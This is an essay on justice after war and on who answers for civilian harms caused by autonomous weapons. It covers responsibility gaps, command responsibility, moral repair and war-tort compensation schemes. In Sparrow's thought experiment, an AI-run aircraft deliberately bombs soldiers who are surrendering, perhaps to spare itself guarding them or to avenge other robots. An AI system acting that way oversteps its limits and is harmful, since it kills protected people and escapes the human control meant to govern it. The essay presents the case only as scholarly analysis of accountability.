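# Jus post bellum and accountability for harms from autonomous weapons

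## Justice after war: the principles of Brian Orend and Larry May

Jus post bellum, Latin for "justice after war", is the part of just war theory that deals with how wars end and what the parties owe one another afterwards. It covers peace terms, trials, payments to victims, the rebuilding of ruined towns, and the conditions under which former enemies can live side by side. The philosophers Brian Orend and Larry May developed its best-known modern versions.

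Just war theory is an old tradition whose authors, including Augustine, Aquinas and Grotius, hold that war is sometimes morally right and try to say when. Orend divides the theory into three parts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* (2005). Jus ad bellum covers when going to war is just. It binds heads of state above all, and it has six conditions: a just cause, a right intention, a public declaration by the proper authority, the exhaustion of peaceful means, some probability of success, and benefits in proportion to the harms. Jus in bello covers how armies may justly fight. Commanders and soldiers must not aim at civilians, use more force than their purpose requires, or fail to keep prisoners safe. Jus post bellum covers what justice requires after the war.

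Autonomous weapons raise a special difficulty for the third part. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. If software proposed a strike, a person still approved it, perhaps in seconds, and after the war a court can ask that person why. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision may have been to switch it on, hours earlier and with no particular victim in mind. If the weapon then causes a wrongful harm for which no person can fairly be blamed, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

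### Why the third part came late

Classic just war theory had no separate category for the aftermath of war. In *The Aftermath of War*, the American philosopher Michael Walzer finds that the theory treated the subject as part of jus ad bellum. Leaders could go to war justly only with a good chance of success, so they needed some idea of what success would be, and since their intention had to be right, that outcome had to be morally defensible. This reasoning rested on a simple view of aggression, in which the world was at peace within certain borders, an aggressor broke through them, and the just war restored them. On this view, Walzer writes, "Justice after the war is the same as justice before the war." Reparation serves the same aim of restoration. Nobody can bring back the dead, but the aggressor can compensate the survivors and pay for the ruined cities.

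Walzer's example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power and able to pay reparations. This approach does not work when the regime is aggressive by nature. No one on the Allied side imagined a just end to the Second World War with Hitler still in office, even if he compensated his victims. It also does not work for rescues, because an army that intervenes to stop a massacre cannot sensibly leave the killers in charge. Walzer thinks that rescuers then take on duties that bystanders do not have. On his view, Vietnam had to provide order and a decent government in Cambodia after overthrowing its murderous regime in the 1970s, while China, which had not intervened, had no such duty.

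Orend opened *Justice after War* (2002) by complaining that no treaty had ever regulated the final phase of war. In *The responsibilities of victory*, Alex Bellamy (2008) attributes the rush of interest that followed partly to developments within just war thinking and partly to events, chiefly the efforts to rebuild war-torn societies and the occupation of Iraq.

### Orend's seven principles

In 2002, Orend applied his account to the Gulf War, Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sets it out as seven principles.

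1. Proportionality and publicity. The victors should keep the settlement measured and reasonable, and proclaim it publicly. In general they may not insist on unconditional surrender.
2. Vindication of rights. The settlement should secure the basic rights whose violation justified the war: life and liberty for persons, territory and sovereignty for communities. Orend calls this the main substantive goal.
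3. Discrimination. The victors must distinguish between the leaders, the soldiers and the civilians of the defeated country. Civilians have a reasonable immunity from punitive measures, so sweeping economic sanctions are out.
4. Punishment of leaders. If the defeated country was a blatant aggressor, its leaders should face fair and public international trials.
5. Punishment of soldiers. Soldiers who committed war crimes should face investigation and possible trial, and this goes for all sides, the winners included.
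6. Compensation. The victors may demand money, within the bounds of proportionality and discrimination. They may not usually levy a poll tax on civilians, and they must leave the loser enough to begin its own reconstruction.
7. Rehabilitation. The victors may reform the aggressor's institutions in proportion to how depraved the regime was. This can mean disarmament, retraining for police and judges, human rights education or, at the extreme, a new form of government. Orend admits that this is the most controversial item.

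A just peace should satisfy all seven principles and do more than restore the old order, which led to the war. Orend, quoted by Bellamy, says a just war aims at "a more secure possession of our rights, both individual and collective". He even allows victors to replace a government by force, provided that the war was just and properly fought, the old regime was illegitimate, the new one will be minimally just, and the occupiers respect human rights throughout. He estimates that success takes eight to twelve years, and cites Germany and Japan after 1945 as proof that it is possible. If one party seriously breaks the principles, the others have reason to reopen negotiations or go to arbitration. At most, the breach gives them a just cause for fighting again, and they would still have to meet the other five conditions for going to war.

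Drawing on Kant, Orend argues that the right intention a state needs when it starts a war must include how it will end the war. A government deciding whether to go to war should commit itself at that point to rules for fighting and for stopping, and should not proceed if it cannot. Taken seriously, this demands a lot of the government, which would have to show that it understands the country it means to enter, test whether its plan is feasible, and announce what it will owe during and after the war. By the same reasoning, a government that fields autonomous weapons should be able to say, before the first launch, who will investigate and who will pay when one of them kills a civilian.

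### May's six principles and the virtue of taking less

May draws on the sixteenth-century Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria and the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. His *After War Ends* (2012) has parts on retribution, reconciliation, rebuilding, restitution and reparation, and proportionality. May and his co-editor Elizabeth Edenberg explain these six ideas one at a time.

In *Jus Post Bellum and Transitional Justice*, May and Edenberg use retribution to mean calling to account the people who started an unjust war or fought unjustly. Reconciliation is a lasting peace in which former enemies respect one another's rights and are equal before the law. Rebuilding is the responsibility of everyone who took part in the devastation. Grotius held all soldiers who join in burning a city responsible for the total damage, and whether the just side must help rebuild has been one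 of the hardest questions in the debate for centuries. Restitution is the return of what was taken, or its equivalent. Reparation is repair or remedy for what the war damaged, including injuries, though international lawyers use the word more broadly for any way of making good a wrong, including restitution, money and apology. Proportionality requires that applying the other five principles does not cause the population more harm than it relieves.

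They call these principles desiderata, a term they take from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. The parties must satisfy each one at least in part, though perhaps none in full. May needs this standard to be looser than Orend's because his principles conflict with one another. Trying a popular leader, for example, satisfies retribution but may wreck reconciliation. May and Forcehimes write in *Morality, Jus Post Bellum, and International Law* that one of the most important questions in the field is when it might be right not to prosecute leaders who have clearly caused harm. Giving a court several aims does not remove the conflict. In East Timor, supporters of a local tribunal hoped that it would both prosecute those responsible for mass atrocities and be a visible symbol of the rule of law. Jovana Davidovic, a contributor to the same volume, argues that it did neither, and that secondary aims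 usually thwart the primary one.

May's solution is meionexia, a Greek word for accepting less than one is due. Its opposite is pleonexia, grasping for more than one's share. In *Reparations, Restitution, and Transitional Justice* he traces the history of the word, which mostly names a fault. Xenophon used it to describe a soldier who thinks himself a worse man than his neighbours. Grotius still treated it as a vice in 1605, when he was defending the right of the Dutch fleet to keep captured booty. Twenty years later, in his treatise on war and peace, he advised victors to moderate even their justified demands so that peace might come more easily. May and Edenberg place this advice among what Grotius called internal obligations, which come from conscience and humanity, while external obligations come from explicit law. A victor who insists on everything he is due may therefore be within his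 legal rights and still act badly.

May also considers it a virtue for victors to take less than they are due, but a vice for victims, who should "still demand all that is their due". When there is not enough for everyone, he puts the most vulnerable first, for much the same reason that soldiers must spare civilians in wartime. He does ask victims not to press for a leader's trial if the prosecution would badly damage reconciliation. In return for this sacrifice, he thinks they should at least receive compensation. This exchange is relevant to autonomous weapons, where there may be no trial simply because there is no defendant.

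### May a just victor claim everything from a ruined aggressor?

Orend and May both answer no, for different reasons and with different bills at the end.

Orend treats the limit on what a victor may take as part of justice itself. "To beggar thy neighbor is to pick future fights," he writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and a victor who takes too much has broken the terms of a just peace. Within that limit, the aggressor pays those it attacked. Orend is also uneasy about who pays within the aggressor state. Walzer accepts that the burden will reach every taxpayer, including opponents of the war and, through their families, small children. Walzer regards this as a consequence of citizenship and calls the result "not perfect, but as good as it can be". One reviewer of *Justice after War* defended that view by comparing citizens to shareholders, who lose money when managers do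 wrong. In a note, Orend doubted the comparison because shareholders chose to risk their money for gain, while citizenship is less voluntary and far weightier.

May accepts that the victor has a claim to compensation but asks the victor not to press it, and the victor might even have to pay. After the First World War the Allies penalised Germany heavily, partly at the expense of German victims who got nothing, and many people trace the next war to the resentment this caused. According to May, the victors of the Second World War bore most of the cost of repair in Germany and Japan and got a durable peace. Suppose that a war does 100 billion dollars of damage and that the aggressor could pay 30 billion and still rebuild. Under Orend's principles, the victor may ask for about 30 billion, and his principle of compensation doesn't specify who should cover the other 70 billion. Under May's, the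 victor should be ready to ask for less than 30 billion, victims on both sides can still claim their full losses, and anyone able to help makes up the difference.

*Reparations, Restitution, and Transitional Justice* proposes a worldwide no-fault insurance fund for that last purpose, an idea May himself calls controversial and largely impractical for now. Every state would pay in, and the fund would compensate victims of war and mass atrocity regardless of who won or who was to blame. The philosopher Joel Feinberg had suggested something similar for drunk drivers, who would all pay into a pool to compensate the people some of them injure. May thinks states are reckless about war in much the same way.

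An aggressor might welcome this arrangement, since others would help repair the damage he caused. May replies that clear aggressors and clear defenders are rare, and he concedes that a state attacked "in an utterly unprovoked way" might escape some or all of the duty to pay. This concession weakens his position more than he acknowledges. Leveringhaus and Khvostova observe that writers on the three-part scheme have mostly had in mind self-defence against an aggressor, the case in which May is most willing to excuse the victor from paying. The problem affects the victor's own duty more than the fund, since bystander states would still contribute.

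### Bellamy on duties, Lazar on peacebuilding

Bellamy doubts that justice after war yet amounts to a third part of just war theory. He sorts writers on the subject into minimalists and maximalists, though he grants that most move between the two. Minimalists set limits on what victors may do. Victors may secure themselves, recover what the enemy took and punish the perpetrators, or they may settle for less. If they occupy territory, they must administer it and respect the laws in force there unless absolutely prevented. Maximalists hold that victory brings positive duties, and that neglecting them undermines the justice of the whole war. Kenneth Roth, for example, argued that the 2003 invasion of Iraq could not count as a humanitarian intervention because the allies had failed to provide for reconstruction.

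Bellamy objects that Orend starts from what a victor is permitted to do but ends up treating those permissions as obligations. The permissions are also questionable because they rest on the just causes that Grotius and the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel recognised, which included punishing wrongdoers and recovering property. The United Nations Charter now allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority.

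Walzer answers half of this by deriving the positive duties from what the state has done. On his account, a state that overthrows a government becomes responsible for the people who lived under it, within the limits of what it can achieve and what those people regard as legitimate rule. Which list of rights a victor may enforce remains unsettled. The dispute matters in practice to civilians on the losing side. A list of limits on what the victor may take gives them no claim to payment when the victor's weapons kill their relatives, because such a claim requires at least one positive duty.

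Seth Lazar's *Scepticism about Jus Post Bellum* goes further and criticizes the priorities themselves. He argues that compensation would consume all the available resources. The unjust side would owe millions of dollars for each wrongful death, including lost earnings and suffering, and there may be tens of thousands of victims. The just side would also owe a great deal, in the same way that someone who rightly damages a private jetty while rescuing a crew in a storm, or burns the furniture in a stranger's cabin to avoid freezing, still owes the owner. Much of the money would go to people who need it less, because a landowner with ruined fields has lost more than a slum-dweller whose shack is gone, even though the slum-dweller may starve. The burden would also fall on people who were not responsible for the war. German taxpayers were still paying for the First World War in 2010, and Saddam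 Hussein let Iraqis suffer rather than sell oil while a United Nations commission took thirty percent of the proceeds. Finally, every claim would revive the dispute over which side was in the right.

Lazar is nearly as doubtful about punishment. A leader who will stand trial only if he loses has a reason to avoid war, but once at war he has a reason to fight to the last. If the enemy will surrender in return for an amnesty, Lazar says, perhaps not even one innocent person may die so that the victor can refuse it. He also does not trust victors to punish fairly, and wants just multilateral institutions in place first. In his view, war creates some of the duties that follow it but does not determine what they are. Those duties belong to a wider ethics of peacebuilding, in which resources go where they do most good and the whole international community contributes.

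May's fund meets part of this. It spreads the cost beyond the defeated population and allows payment without first deciding who was at fault, although a fund that pays by loss would still favour the landowner. As for reopening old arguments, Margaret Walker, whose essay May and Forcehimes summarise, thinks victims have a right to an investigation because it affirms their dignity, identifies those responsible and helps to prevent a repetition. Much of the field has moved towards Lazar's order of priorities. Helen Frowe (2021), in *The ethics of war*, names the field's central concerns as restraining victors, rebuilding and securing a lasting peace, but still includes reparations and punishment in the subject.

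Lazar's case is strongest for a country in ruins and weakest for a single wrongful strike by a rich state. He accepts that compensation may make sense where the harm is limited and a careful judicial process can establish who is liable, and he thinks it "wholly necessary and justified" for a state to punish its own soldiers' crimes. One strike on the wrong building does limited harm, but it is hard to establish who is liable when the weapon is autonomous. His jetty and cabin examples suggest a solution, since in both somebody owes money without having done anything blameworthy. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof later proposed a comparable liability for states, which she called war torts.

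Orend's list covers leaders, soldiers and civilians, but not a machine that picks its own target. None of the twelve chapter titles in May's *After War Ends* mentions weapons. In a debate that began in 2007, other philosophers asked who could justly be punished for what such a machine does.

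## Whom to punish and whom to forgive: the debate from 2007

The debate started with *Killer Robots* (2007), by Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. Sparrow imagined an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and its orders were clear. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may have been avenging other robots. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes trial. Sparrow asked who could be tried for the aircraft's attack.

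### Sparrow's three suspects

Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the people killed in it, especially civilians. In his view, an army that kills without anyone being responsible treats its enemies "like vermin" and leaves their relatives with no one to tell them why. The rule against attacking civilians also presupposes that there is a person it binds. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to find the person responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, since nobody decides who will step on them.

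Sparrow thinks it is fair to blame the programmers only if they were negligent. If they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyer accepted that risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience will make choices that its makers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

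Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, on the grounds that he accepts a risk when he sends the weapon out, as he does when he orders long-range artillery fire that may miss its target. Sparrow replies that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, chooses its own targets, and that its orders influence the choice without determining it. He argues that punishing the officer therefore becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

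The remaining candidate for punishment is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment must make the offender suffer, and that a machine's suffering must be real enough that people would owe it amends if it later proved innocent. He doubts that machines will ever reach this point. If one did, he argues, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be as serious as sending a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

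Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough that his commander does not control him but too young to be responsible for what he does. Since someone has to be responsible and nobody is, he concludes that using such weapons is unethical. An army could still blame the officer, but that might be unjust to him. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem, but Sparrow expected armies to drop the requirement eventually, because combat was getting faster and an enemy could cut the communication links.

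Andreas Matthias coined the phrase "responsibility gap" in 2004 for learning machines in general. Sparrow's version is much narrower because it covers only machines that form their own beliefs and act on their own reasons. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) points out that no such military robot existed at the time. Sparrow himself wrote that "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A drone that compares camera images with a list of target types does not choose its own ends, so his argument as it stands doesn't apply to it. The legal version of the argument still applies, because it depends only on what the people around the machine intended, knew and could control.

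### Intent, knowledge and control

The fullest legal version of the argument is Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), a joint report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. A crime consists of an act and a mental state (mens rea). A machine can perform the act, for example by attacking civilians, but it has no intentions, and international courts generally try only human beings. Human Rights Watch thinks the person who launched the weapon is directly liable only if he did so intending to commit a crime, and he may not have intended one.

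The mental element matters so much in war because the law permits some killing of civilians. An attack on a military target may lawfully kill bystanders if the expected harm is not out of proportion to the military advantage. A civilian's death therefore does not prove a crime, and a court has to ask what the attacker intended and knew.

Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means foreseeing a harm and accepting the risk, should be enough to convict someone. An officer might know that his weapon sometimes confuses tractors with tanks and send it over farmland anyway, without wanting to kill farmers. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the International Criminal Court reads its mental requirement strictly, and in the Katanga case it declined to extend liability to people who foresaw a risk and accepted it. On that reading, the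 court would probably not convict the officer.

Human Rights Watch argues that command responsibility is hard to apply to autonomous weapons, even though a commander can be guilty under it without having wanted the crime. He is liable if he knew or had reason to know of crimes by subordinates under his effective control and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A machine has no mens rea, so strictly it commits no crime for the commander to prevent, and punishing it would be pointless. He may also be unable to stop it, because it attacks faster than he can react or because the radio link has failed. A commander who can neither stop nor punish a subordinate does not have effective control.

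Knowledge is the hardest part to apply. A commander must investigate once he has alarming enough information. Human Rights Watch leaves open whether a robot that mistakes a civilian for a fighter puts him on notice about that robot only, or about every robot with the same programming. It also leaves open whether the mistake warns him that the robot may misjudge how many bystanders an attack will kill. A court can convict a soldier who murders a civilian before his commander suspects anything, but if a machine kills the civilian, there is no one to convict, and the machine can kill again until somebody is on notice.

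This makes the gap partly temporary. A commander who keeps using the weapon after its first reported failure has been warned. The argument that a machine cannot commit a crime is also weaker if the court treats the machine as a weapon and the commander as its user. Human Rights Watch answers that the commander would rarely have foreseen the civilian deaths. Either way, his liability depends on what he could have foreseen, which depends on how well the weapon was tested.

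Human Rights Watch wants states to ban autonomous weapons, and one of its reasons concerns justice after war. Orend and May both want wrongdoers to face trial. Human Rights Watch adds that naming the guilty individual keeps victims from blaming a whole people, and that such collective blame can provoke revenge and obstruct reconciliation.

### What people still answer for

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) turn Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. Their example is the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in and around Uganda. They think the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are unambiguously responsible for the killings those children carried out. They argue that handing a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it is negligent, even when the task is permissible and the person is nearly competent,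 and they think the same is true of a nearly autonomous robot. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for the responsible people along the military chain of command. Wood (2024), in *Reply to “Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence”*, argues that in almost every case somebody is plainly responsible for the decision to deploy and for everything that follows from it.

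The international lawyer Marta Bo explains in more detail who these people are. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who had argued that soldiers' honest mistakes already go unpunished, so autonomous weapon systems (AWS) are a concern only if they widen this accountability gap. He expects them to make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Bo agrees that the gap is old but denies that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can cleanly compare human errors with machine errors, because most military AI works together with people. One of her examples is Lavender, a decision-support system that Israel used to mark people in Gaza as targets. A source told +972 Magazine that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. If the target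 was wrong, the programmers, the workers who labelled the data and the officer who authorised the bombing may all have contributed.

Bo therefore expects prosecutors to focus less on people who launch unlawful attacks and more on people who fail to supervise the system. She expects courts to move from intent towards knowledge and risk, asking what a developer or commander could foresee and how well he understood the weapon. She had no cases to go on, since in 2025 nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with such a system. In civil aviation, people went on blaming pilots for accidents even as automation took over more of the flying. Kate Devitt (2022) fears that soldiers will be blamed in the same way when armies put them in positions where they cannot use their own judgement. She considers a person blameworthy only if he understood the situation, was able to intervene and was free to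 decide. By this test, the officer with 20 seconds is arguably not blameworthy, but the general who set the pace may well be.

The reply covers many of the cases that worry people. It applies to a commander who sends an untested weapon into a town, a commander who keeps using a model that has already killed civilians, and an operator who sees an attack going wrong and doesn't use the abort switch. Convicting them may still require courts to accept recklessness as sufficient for guilt. But the reply leaves no one to blame when everyone was careful, and Bo adds that with some kinds of AI it may be impossible to trace what caused the error.

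Simpson and Müller use a bridge to illustrate harm that occurs even though everyone took proper care. Engineers build the bridge to the required standard and an inspector approves it, but a once-in-300-years flood brings it down. Nobody is at fault, because building a bridge strong enough for that flood would have wasted money needed elsewhere. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level, and they accept that killer robots create a "blameworthiness gap" when they fail outside it. Sometimes a single failure does not show whether a product met its standard, as when one patient hallucinates after taking a malaria drug that may cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000. In their view, a company that sells a drug it knows can do serious harm is responsible for that harm, even where it is not to blame.

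A state that accepts one wrong target in every 1,000 attacks by its weapons should expect about five in 5,000 attacks. Its officials know this in advance, but they can't know which families will suffer. If the testing was honest and the standard defensible, it is hard to name anyone who committed a crime against those families.

### Arnott's test: the peace a weapon allows

In *A Jus Post Bellum Analysis of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a master's thesis at the University of York, Arnott (2017) examines what such families need after the war. Arnott accepts that these weapons may obey the rules of war at least as well as soldiers do, but asks whether the weapons make peace harder to reach.

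His premise is that a just war aims at peace, so the means of war should be judged by the peace they allow. Philosophers call this the dependence approach, because the justice of the war depends partly on its aftermath. According to Arnott, James Pattison objected that this is too demanding, since a war that seems intuitively just could turn out unjust because of what followed. Pattison added that many accounts of jus ad bellum already consider long-term consequences, and that a government can't use a test for guidance when it has to decide if nobody can apply that test until the war is over.

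Arnott answers that an intuition is no reason to call a war just when the war fails the criteria. As for guidance, he thinks Pattison wrongly assumes there is a single verdict at the end. A government faces one test before the war, when it must have the right intention, and another afterwards, when it must act on that intention. If events outside its control prevent this, its earlier acts were still just.

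This is a good answer, but it weakens the case against the weapons. A state that fields them because it sincerely expects them to kill fewer civilians would seem to pass the early test. Arnott can object only if the state could foresee that the weapons would obstruct the peace, so he has to show that they would.

Some of Arnott's evidence comes from combat. George Ashurst, who fought in the First World War, remembered a German carrying a ladder to a wounded comrade on top of an outhouse while five or six rifles were aimed at him. The officer told his men not to fire. In the Second World War, German prisoners often said that veterans of the first had advised them to surrender to the first Americans they saw, because Americans had a reputation for fair play. Arnott doubts that a machine could show such mercy. A machine that reliably spared surrendering soldiers might earn the same reputation,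 however, so the second example supports his doubt less than the first does.

Most of Arnott's argument concerns moral repair, a term he takes from Margaret Walker that means restoring trust and moral relations between wrongdoers and those they wronged. He treats the machine as the wrongdoer, in the limited sense that it causes unjust harm, and asks whether it could take part in forgiveness, reconciliation and truth telling.

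For Arnott, to forgive is to give up justified resentment against a wrongdoer. The philosopher Charles Griswold lists what the wrongdoer must do: take responsibility, disown the deed, feel and express regret, commit to becoming someone who does not injure others, and show that he understands the damage. A machine can carry out an attack without understanding why it was wrong. Armies also have little reason to build in that understanding, since a weapon with a conscience might refuse orders. The victim, in turn, must see the offender as a fallible human being like herself. Arnott thinks she sacrifices some of her self-respect if she forgives something that cannot repent. Forgiveness does not rule out punishment, because she can forgive the person and still condemn the act.

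Reconciliation restores a relationship between people or groups, and courts or truth commissions can support it. Perpetrators have to face justice and acknowledge what they did, and Arnott argues that a machine can do neither. To show how much this matters, he cites William Long and Peter Brecke's study of ten civil conflicts. In seven of them, including South Africa and Mozambique, peace came through a process in which people acknowledged the harm, gave up revenge and publicly expressed forgiveness.

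Truth telling needs both facts and acknowledgement. Arnott concedes that a machine's video and records may supply the facts more accurately than a soldier's memory. But a recording cannot express remorse or explain to a family why their son died.

He does not conclude that the weapons are impermissible. If they wrongly kill fewer people, there is less to repair, and he leaves readers to decide whether that outweighs the loss.

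### Who else could acknowledge the wrong?

A cruise missile cannot repent either, and the people who fire one may never meet the families of the dead. Sparrow argued in a later article that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to that article, rejects the moral line he drew between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. The two still differ somewhat when it comes to moral repair. When a missile hits what its crew aimed at, somebody chose that target and can explain the choice. When a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians (Heller's example, quoted by Bo), the soldier who fired it in good faith has no crime to confess. With an autonomous weapon, nobody chooses the particular target even when everything works. The problem Arnott found is therefore an old one that autonomous weapons would make far more common.

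Arnott says a commander could not speak for the machine. A commander who had no control over the act would be like a parent apologising for a grown-up child, he argues, and victims would get only partial closure. But unlike the parent, the commander sent the weapon out to kill. Arnott's own chapter on forgiveness also weakens his conclusion, because he argues there that groups can do wrong and be forgiven. He borrows from May the idea that members of a group share responsibility if they caused a harm, helped to cause it or failed to prevent it. The people who chose, tested and launched the weapon seem to fit that description, at least where they could have prevented the harm.

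Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a senior military or political figure publicly agrees in advance, as a condition of holding office, to answer for whatever the machines do. They admit that this resembles scapegoating but say that informed consent makes it fair. It would not work well in a criminal court, since agreeing to take the blame does not give anyone the intent that a war crime requires. It is better suited to acknowledgement, because the official can truthfully tell a victim's family that the state chose this weapon, knew it would sometimes be wrong, and made him answerable for it.

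A state can go further and change its rules. Devitt adopts the political scientist Neta Crawford's view that military organisations are moral agents, because their procedures and rules of engagement produce much of the civilian harm they describe as accidental. Critics object that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. If Griswold's conditions are right, that probably makes full forgiveness impossible, but an apology and a public record are still possible. Long and Brecke's findings on wars between states support this modest hope. Reconciliation in those cases worked through voluntary, irrevocable offers that required sacrifice, and public acknowledgement of harm made the offers more credible. Governments can make such offers even if whoever fired the weapon does not confess.

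The most difficult case for Arnott is sulh, a customary way of settling disputes in Iraq. The offender hides while a respected sheikh negotiates a blood price with the victim's family, and once they agree, nobody may take revenge. Arnott calls this an apology or a repair of society rather than reconciliation, because the wrongdoer takes no part and the family may go on resenting him. For a family whose relative died in an autonomous strike, it may be the most that anyone can offer. Sulh also takes more than money, and Arnott quotes a 2008 field note from Iraq warning foreign forces that families who received government compensation without sulh "will still be your enemies".

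## Compensation without guilt: war torts and claims commissions, 2016 to 2026

The field note from Iraq warned that families who take money without an apology may stay hostile, but most civilians harmed in war never get any money. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* says they are "nearly always left to pick up the pieces on their own" and proposes covering them with a scheme like the one that has covered American military contractors for eighty years.

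Suppose Northland, at war with Southland, sends an autonomous weapon to find rocket launchers. The weapon mistakes irrigation pipes on trailers for launchers and destroys a village, killing 40 people. Northland tested the weapon in good faith, and nobody in its army intended the deaths or knew of a serious risk. A criminal court probably could not convict anyone. The villagers' chance of compensation depends on whether Northland broke the law and on whether their own government will pursue it.

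### What a state already owes

State responsibility is a state's duty under international law to answer for its unlawful acts and repair the damage. It does not depend on convicting anyone. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) explains that it arises when an act that the law attributes to the state breaches one of the state's obligations. The state must then restore what it destroyed if it can and pay compensation if it can't. Where neither is enough, it owes satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. In a 1928 judgment quoted in Reisman's *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, an international court held that the state must undo the effects of its breach as fully as it can.

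Northland could hardly deny that the attack was its own act. Crootof thinks the state is responsible whether the weapon is compared to a shell or to a soldier. Northland's better defence is that it broke no rule, since a reasonable mistake after proper precautions is arguably not a breach. If a court agreed, Northland would owe nothing. It would also owe nothing if the launchers had been real and the 40 deaths were not excessive compared with the advantage of destroying them.

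Even if Northland did break the law, it would owe reparation to Southland. Haim Abraham, in *Frameworks for Accountability*, finds this rule in the International Court of Justice's 2022 judgment on what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Individuals benefit from reparation but have no right to it and cannot bring the case themselves. Southland might decide not to sue, or give up the claim in return for better peace terms. If it did sue, it would normally have to prove a sufficiently direct link between the breach and the damage. But the court held that the burden of proof can shift to whichever state is better placed to establish a fact. Northland has the weapon's records and test results, so a court would have good reason to shift the burden to Northland.

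The villagers could instead sue in a national court, but *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) describes states' immunity from civil suits over wartime losses as nearly complete. It argues that the usual policy reasons do not justify this immunity.

### Flight 655 and the companies behind Aegis

On 3 July 1988 the American warship Vincennes pursued Iranian gunboats into Iran's waters and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, 66 of them children. The ship's new combat system, Aegis, could select and attack targets by itself, but the crew was using it in a less autonomous mode. According to Crootof, Aegis labelled the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and the crew authorised it to fire despite data suggesting that the aircraft was no threat.

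Iran sued the United States for reparation at the International Court of Justice. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, and in 1996 it settled by agreeing to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. It never admitted fault or publicly punished anyone in the navy. The settlement therefore resembles an ex gratia payment, which is money paid to victims without admitting a legal duty to pay, although the pending lawsuit probably helped bring it about.

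In the United States, relatives of some of the dead also sued the government and the companies that had built Aegis. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of both claims. It held that neither the government nor the weapon's manufacturers owed a duty of reasonable care in combat to the people US forces fired on.

Foreign villagers would face further obstacles. International law generally gives them no civil claim against a company. The US Alien Tort Statute lets foreigners sue over some breaches of international law, but the Supreme Court presumes that it does not cover events abroad unless they have a strong enough connection with the United States. The families would also have to prove what went wrong, which is difficult because large teams write programs with millions of lines of code and no member knows the whole program. If the weapon met a defensible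 standard, there may be no defect to find.

### Three versions of war torts

A tort is a civil wrong, such as injuring someone through careless driving, for which the victim can claim damages. In 2016 Crootof defined a war tort as a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which a state is responsible, whether or not anyone committed a crime. She proposed strict liability for autonomous weapons, meaning that the state would pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

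Crootof's main reason for favoring strict liability is that when an accident happens without negligence, the state that used the weapon should bear the loss. Under a negligence rule, the victims would bear it. National courts already apply strict liability to activities that stay dangerous however careful people are, such as keeping a dangerous animal. Strict liability also gives a state a reason to use the weapon less, because every launch adds to what it may have to pay. Under a negligence rule, a careful state could launch as many weapons as it likes without owing compensation. Crootof would let the state defend itself by proving that a victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

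Under this version, Northland pays for the village if its weapon seriously violated humanitarian law, and no one has to find out who was careless. But Northland can still argue that a reasonable mistake is not a violation. Crootof appears to treat the destruction of a village full of civilians as a violation regardless of intent, and a government facing a large bill would contest that.

Crootof's later article, also called *War Torts* (2022), avoids this problem by proposing that states pay for lawful as well as unlawful harm to civilians, and it no longer limits the idea to autonomous weapons. The villagers would have to show only that Northland's operation caused their losses. They could claim compensation even if the launchers were real or a pilot had dropped the bombs.

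In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) weighs tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds, national courts and mixtures of these as ways to handle claims. She also considers who should be able to claim, how serious the harm must be and what defences a state may raise. A tribunal might require the villagers to bring a case against Northland and connect each loss to its weapon. A fund could pay them on proof of the loss alone, much as May's insurance fund would. The fund would probably pay sooner, but there might be no public finding that Northland destroyed the village.

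### Does paying excuse the killing?

Crootof borrows a distinction from the legal scholar John Coffee: "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits." She thinks tort law suits autonomous weapons because armies find them too useful to give up and they may prove more humane than soldiers. Anyone who used one to murder villagers would still face trial, since the same act can be both a war crime and a war tort. She opposes convicting people for mere negligence because fatal accidents are so common in war that nearly every commander would become a war criminal, and the label would lose its force.

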